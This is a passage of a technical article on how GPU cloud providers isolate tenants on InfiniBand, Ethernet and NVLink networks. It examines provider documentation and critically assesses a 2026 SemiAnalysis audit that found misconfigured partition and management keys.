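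The monitoring system raises a similar problem. Every server runs an agent, called Clustermapper, that sends test packets along chosen paths to nearby switches and back. Together the agents test every link in the network each millisecond, which lets OpenAI find faulty links quickly. On a shared network, a tenant who could send the same packets might be able to use the packets' delays to observe other tenants' traffic. The monitoring system is also itself a neighbour of the training jobs, because it sends packets over the same links.

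OpenAI's one claim about separation between jobs is that MRC spreads traffic so evenly that jobs sharing a cluster "do not impact one another's performance". The seven-to-one congestion test supports this on a small scale, since the victim connection lost no speed. Both the test and OpenAI's experience involve senders that follow the protocol, so the claim covers accidental interference between an organisation's own jobs, but not interference from a tenant who changes the card's behaviour.

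#### Moving jobs between users and sites

Dynamic allocation makes clean handover important even with only a few users. If Microsoft moves a group of servers from its own researchers to OpenAI, it needs to take the same precautions as between any two customers. Microsoft's two articles on Fairwater don't describe how it handles this handover.

Microsoft has also built a dedicated fibre network between the sites so that a job can use GPUs in several states. The MRC paper mentions an extension of its routing scheme that forwards packets between clusters. RDMA packets with readable memory keys might therefore travel outside the building, where more people could reach the cables. Microsoft doesn't mention encryption on these links in its articles. It may well encrypt them, as AWS does for all traffic that leaves its facilities, but a customer would have to ask.

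## What documents and audits show about neoclouds

Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPU servers. Their manuals usually explain how a customer gets a partition, but seldom how the company protects it. A security audit of neoclouds, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, described two InfiniBand networks with faulty partitions.

### What customers rent

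Neoclouds sell RDMA clusters in three main forms:

- Bare metal. In Lambda's Private Cloud, for example, the customer gets root on every compute server.
- Whole-node VMs. Nebius' *InfiniBand™ networking for Compute virtual machines with GPUs* describes VMs with eight GPUs, each with its own 400-gigabit network card. Crusoe's *Managing InfiniBand networking* lists VMs with eight InfiniBand cards. Servers of this kind usually hold eight GPUs, so each VM probably fills one.
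- Managed Kubernetes or Slurm. The provider also runs the software that assigns the customer's jobs to servers. Slurm is a job scheduler that comes from supercomputing.

One company may sell several of these. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0 Platinum*, CoreWeave offers Slurm running on Kubernetes, Kubernetes alone, and bare metal without a scheduler. CoreWeave runs its Kubernetes service on physical servers without a hypervisor and promises that each server in the service has only one tenant.

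A managed service can reduce what a hostile customer controls. For instance, customers of Lambda's managed Kubernetes service can't log in to the servers over SSH. But a customer who is allowed to run privileged containers could still have much of root's power.

In all these products, customers appear to get whole GPU servers, so they don't share RDMA cards and their isolation depends mainly on the network.

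### Partitions, dedicated links and overlays

Nebius gives each GPU cluster a unique P_Key, so a customer with two clusters has two separate partitions, as with Azure's scale sets. A GPU cluster is a group of VMs that the customer creates on one of Nebius' physical InfiniBand networks, which several customers may share. All the VMs in a cluster must belong to the same project, and the customer can add a VM to a cluster only when creating the VM.

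Crusoe leaves more of this to the customer, who chooses an InfiniBand network, creates a partition in it and selects that partition when launching each VM. Each network can have up to five partitions. The customer has to stop a VM before moving it to another partition. Jobs in the same partition can reach each other. Crusoe's recommended settings for NVIDIA's communication library include one for virtual functions, which suggests that the VMs receive virtual functions and the host keeps control of the physical cards.

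In these guides, neither company specifies whether tenants are limited members of the default partition or which management keys it sets. Either setting can expose a customer whose own partition is configured correctly.

Lambda's *Security posture* states that 1-Click Clusters customers share an InfiniBand fabric, but that each customer's traffic crosses only physical links dedicated to that customer. Unlike a partition, this would also keep one customer from congesting another's links. Lambda doesn't explain how it reserves the links or protects the subnet manager. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0 Silver* reported that Lambda was still working to introduce InfiniBand security keys for tenant isolation.

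The management servers in 1-Click Clusters may be easier to attack than the InfiniBand network. They are virtual machines on hardware that customers share, and by default anyone on the internet can reach their SSH login. They provide a route into the compute servers, so an attacker who broke out of a neighbouring VM might reach a training cluster without attacking InfiniBand.

Lambda's Private Cloud avoids shared switches by giving one customer the entire network. All the compute servers can reach each other without restriction, so customers who want to separate their own jobs have to do it themselves.

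CoreWeave uses DPUs to separate customers on Ethernet. Each server in its Kubernetes service has a BlueField-3 DPU that runs CoreWeave's own software. According to the company's *Nimbus*, this software assigns the server to the customer's private networks and handles VXLAN, while the rack's switches only forward packets. CoreWeave says the DPU's processors are isolated from the server's, but it doesn't say whether it uses NVIDIA's zero-trust mode, which blocks the server's private link to the DPU.

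CoreWeave's guide doesn't explain how the company separates customers on the back-end network, which carries training traffic over InfiniBand or, on GB300 servers, RoCE over NVIDIA's Spectrum-X. The guide covers only the speed of both and the congestion control of Spectrum-X. CoreWeave may well use P_Keys on InfiniBand, but a customer would have to ask CoreWeave to confirm it.

### Software that sets the boundaries on several networks

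A server in a newer cluster may be on Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, each with its own management system. If the provider reassigns the server on Ethernet but not on InfiniBand, the new customer can end up in the old customer's partition. Automation software is meant to prevent this by using a single record of which servers each tenant has. Netris sells software that applies such a record to all three networks and to DPUs.

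Bridge GPU CMS is a similar product. Gopalshetty, in *Automated InfiniBand Network Isolation with Bridge GPU CMS*, describes how it works on InfiniBand:

1. The software finds the switches, servers and port GUIDs on the network.
2. When the provider adds a tenant, the software creates a unique P_Key.
3. When the provider assigns servers to the tenant, the software adds their GUIDs to that partition through UFM, NVIDIA's management program.

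Gopalshetty says this guarantees isolation. However, none of these steps changes the default partition, so a server in the right tenant's partition could still be a full member of the default one. The provider has to prevent that separately.

NVIDIA Infra Controller handles all three networks too. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes what the tenant creates on each and how the controller enforces it:

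| Network | What the tenant creates | What separates it from others |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | A virtual private cloud (VPC) | A separate routing table on each server's DPU |
| InfiniBand | A partition | A P_Key that the controller sets through UFM |
| NVLink | A logical partition | Partitions that the controller sets through NVLink's management software |

A tenant can attach a server to an InfiniBand partition only if the partition belongs to that tenant, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions*. The controller marks a new server as ready only after every network the tenant requested has the right configuration. When the tenant gives up the server, the controller reports it as deleted only after the server has left all of that tenant's partitions. The DPU keeps the server on an administrative network between tenants and whenever the server's configuration is unknown,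 so a missing record cuts the server off instead of exposing it.

The NVLink boundary protects GPU memory directly, because GPUs in the same NVLink partition can share memory. NVIDIA says each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time and partitions don't share links. A partition can't extend beyond one NVLink domain, which is usually a rack. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, the controller therefore creates a second physical partition if a tenant's logical partition extends into another rack, and GPUs in the two racks can't share memory.

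The controller may take longer to detect a manual mistake on NVLink than on InfiniBand. It checks both every minute by default, but on NVLink it skips racks whose records haven't changed and fully checks each rack only every ten minutes. If an administrator mistakenly changed a partition directly in NVLink's management software, the error could last about ten minutes.

The three boundaries don't have to match, even for one customer. NVIDIA deliberately lets several VPCs use the same NVLink logical partition, so two jobs that can't communicate over Ethernet may still share GPU memory. A customer who uses VPCs to separate jobs should also check the NVLink assignments.

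NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* sets rules for clusters that its cloud partners rent to companies serving AI models. It requires a separate Kubernetes control plane for each tenant and a zero-trust DPU on the front-end network. Its networking requirements specify which back-end technologies the partner must provide, but don't mention P_Keys or management keys. NVIDIA publishes advice on those keys separately, so a partner could meet the networking requirements and still configure InfiniBand badly.

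### How SemiAnalysis tested the clusters

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers extensively, and others more lightly, using the access a customer would have. They looked for wrong settings and outdated software, and they used only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They used AI models to help write demonstrations of these flaws.

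For the two InfiniBand cases, they needed only infiniband-diags, a standard package of diagnostic tools. One provider had already installed it for them.

In a separate case, they ran code in another tenant that they controlled, but through a shared Kubernetes set-up. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) says this set-up went against the software maker's recommendations.

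### 532 endpoints and an active default partition

In the first InfiniBand case, the provider had created a partition for the testers but left the default partition active. The testers ran saquery, a tool that queries the subnet administrator, and received 532 hostnames and endpoints. The hostnames revealed other customers and some of the provider's internal partitions, and the testers stopped at that point.

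The P_Keys explain why their own partition did not protect them, once the membership bit is separated from the partition number:

| P_Key in the first case | Partition | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| 0xa601 | 0x2601, the testers' own | Full |
| 0xffff | 0x7fff, the default | Full |

The first entry would have kept other customers out of the testers' partition, but the second made the testers full members of the default partition. If the other customers' servers were also in the default partition, as they normally are, ordinary packets between those servers and the testers' could have passed the partition check in both directions.

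Nanos and colleagues told the provider to delete the default P_Key and change the SA_Key, which protects sensitive requests to the subnet administrator. Changing the SA_Key doesn't stop packets between tenants, and correcting the partition alone still leaves the administrator's records open to some kinds of misuse.

The advice to delete the default P_Key goes too far if taken literally, because servers need the default partition to look up routes. Making every tenant a limited member of that partition is enough.

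### 80 visible nodes and four that could not connect

The second case is harder to explain. The testers could not get their four servers to answer each other with ibping, a tool that tests whether two InfiniBand ports can communicate. Yet the testers could find 80 nodes on the network with other diagnostic tools. The provider had also not set an M_Key, the management key that protects the settings of cards and switches.

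Nanos and colleagues say that the four servers were full members of both an isolated partition, 0x7001, and the default partition, 0x7fff. They present the default membership as the fault. But NVIDIA's rules let full members of a partition communicate with each other, so the servers should have been able to connect through either partition. Full membership therefore doesn't explain why ibping failed.

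Another explanation is that 0x7001 and 0x7fff were the actual entries in the servers' P_Key tables. Both have a top bit of 0, which means limited membership. Full members would have had 0xf001 and 0xffff. Limited members can't communicate with each other, so the four servers would have been unable to connect through either partition.

This would also be consistent with the 80 visible nodes. One of the testers' tools, ibnetdiscover, explores the network with subnet management packets, which are exempt from partition checks, so it can find servers that share no partition with the user. An M_Key at the protection level NVIDIA recommends, or a firewall for these packets on the testers' cards, should have prevented this discovery.

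If the testers were full members of the default partition, they may have been able to send ordinary packets to other customers' servers. If they were limited members, those packets would have failed the check at any server that was also a limited member. The published numbers fit limited membership better, but Nanos and colleagues may have been naming the partitions instead of quoting the table entries. In that case, something else must have blocked the connection, such as a wrong table in a switch.

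The missing M_Key was serious under either explanation because it might have let a tenant rewrite the partition tables. Nanos and colleagues don't report trying this. The provider told them that it had omitted the key in the rush to deliver the machines and that the cluster was not yet fully commissioned.

### What the testers saw and did not see

In the first case, the testers saw hostnames, endpoints and the names of other customers. In the second, they saw which nodes were on the fabric. An attacker could use this information to estimate the size of a customer's cluster or choose a target.

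Nanos and colleagues did not show that they could read or write another tenant's memory over RDMA, capture that tenant's traffic or change its partition. To reach a neighbour's memory through the default partition, an attacker would still have needed to get past the memory key. The key is weak protection, so the first case could have become more serious, but the test didn't show that it would.

The article also reports that, on one provider's monitoring system, a single access key gave the testers the records of every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. These records included live GPU use, NVLink traffic and the names of Slurm projects. An attacker with that key could have learned about another tenant's training jobs without measuring delays on a shared network.

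### How much weight the audit can bear

The two cases show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Nanos and colleagues don't report how many of the 32 clusters used InfiniBand or how many had faulty keys. The 25 providers also weren't a random sample. They gave clusters to SemiAnalysis for testing, and a provider might prepare a test cluster more carefully than usual or, as in the second case, hand it over before it was ready.

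At least one of the two cases may predate the 2026 tests. Nanos and colleagues mention that in April 2026 a provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or rephrase a published sentence about visible endpoints. That sentence, apparently about the case with 532 endpoints, was based on a test that SemiAnalysis had completed in November 2025. The team said the sentence could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the test date, which it had given as December.

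This exchange makes the finding somewhat more credible, because the provider seems to have objected to the publicity, not the facts. But only SemiAnalysis has described it, and SemiAnalysis doesn't name the provider in either InfiniBand case, so outsiders can't ask the companies for their side.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research and rates GPU clouds, and the article promotes its next set of ratings. The earlier *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 providers and surveyed more than 140 customers. Striking failures attract readers, and a provider can lose business over a poor rating. When providers were slow to respond or confrontational, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors about the flaws. This may have sped up repairs, but it also means SemiAnalysis was not a neutral observer.

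The audit is more credible because the testers used tools that anyone can get, and the faults they describe follow from documented InfiniBand settings. NVIDIA, which has an interest in selling its own remedies, also says that InfiniBand's isolation features "remain underutilized" and attributes this to customers' understanding Ethernet better.

Nanos and colleagues say, for every flaw in the article, they either received written confirmation of a fix or checked the fix themselves. They don't say which applied to the 532 endpoints. In the second case, the provider had to correct the InfiniBand configuration before the remaining tests could run. The reported faults are probably gone from those clusters, but a repair on one cluster doesn't show that the provider has corrected the process that caused the fault.

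SemiAnalysis offers a free program that customers can run on their own clusters. Its security check mainly compares software versions with the minimum safe versions, so a clean result doesn't show that the partitions are correct.

### Why AI labs ask for bare metal

According to Nanos and colleagues, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models rent bare-metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies and generally limit the neocloud to read-only access to their systems. The article attributes these practices to the failures its testers found. The testers broke out of containers and VMs on shared servers, which can't happen between customers who rent whole physical machines. The article doesn't name a lab that gave this reason or quote a contract.

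The provider's access is a separate risk. On the cluster with the missing M_Key, the provider confirmed that one of its SSH keys gave root access to every server. Anyone who stole that key could have taken over the whole cluster, however well the provider had configured the partitions. A lab can reduce this risk by removing the provider's keys and limiting what the provider's staff can change.

Lambda sells clusters on similar terms. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) promises customers dedicated hardware and the ability to revoke the company's access at any time. With the "physical only" option in its Private Cloud, Lambda keeps no logical access after handover. Its staff can still enter the data centre, and data travels unencrypted between the servers and storage, so the customer depends on Lambda's physical security.

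Bare metal alone would not have prevented either InfiniBand fault, because customers with separate servers can still share a network. It could even make such a fault easier to exploit, since neighbouring customers also have root on their servers. A lab can restrict the provider's access only to a limited extent on a shared network, because the provider has to control the switches and the subnet manager to separate its customers, and no single customer can safely take over that role. To keep the provider out of network management as well, the lab needs its own network.
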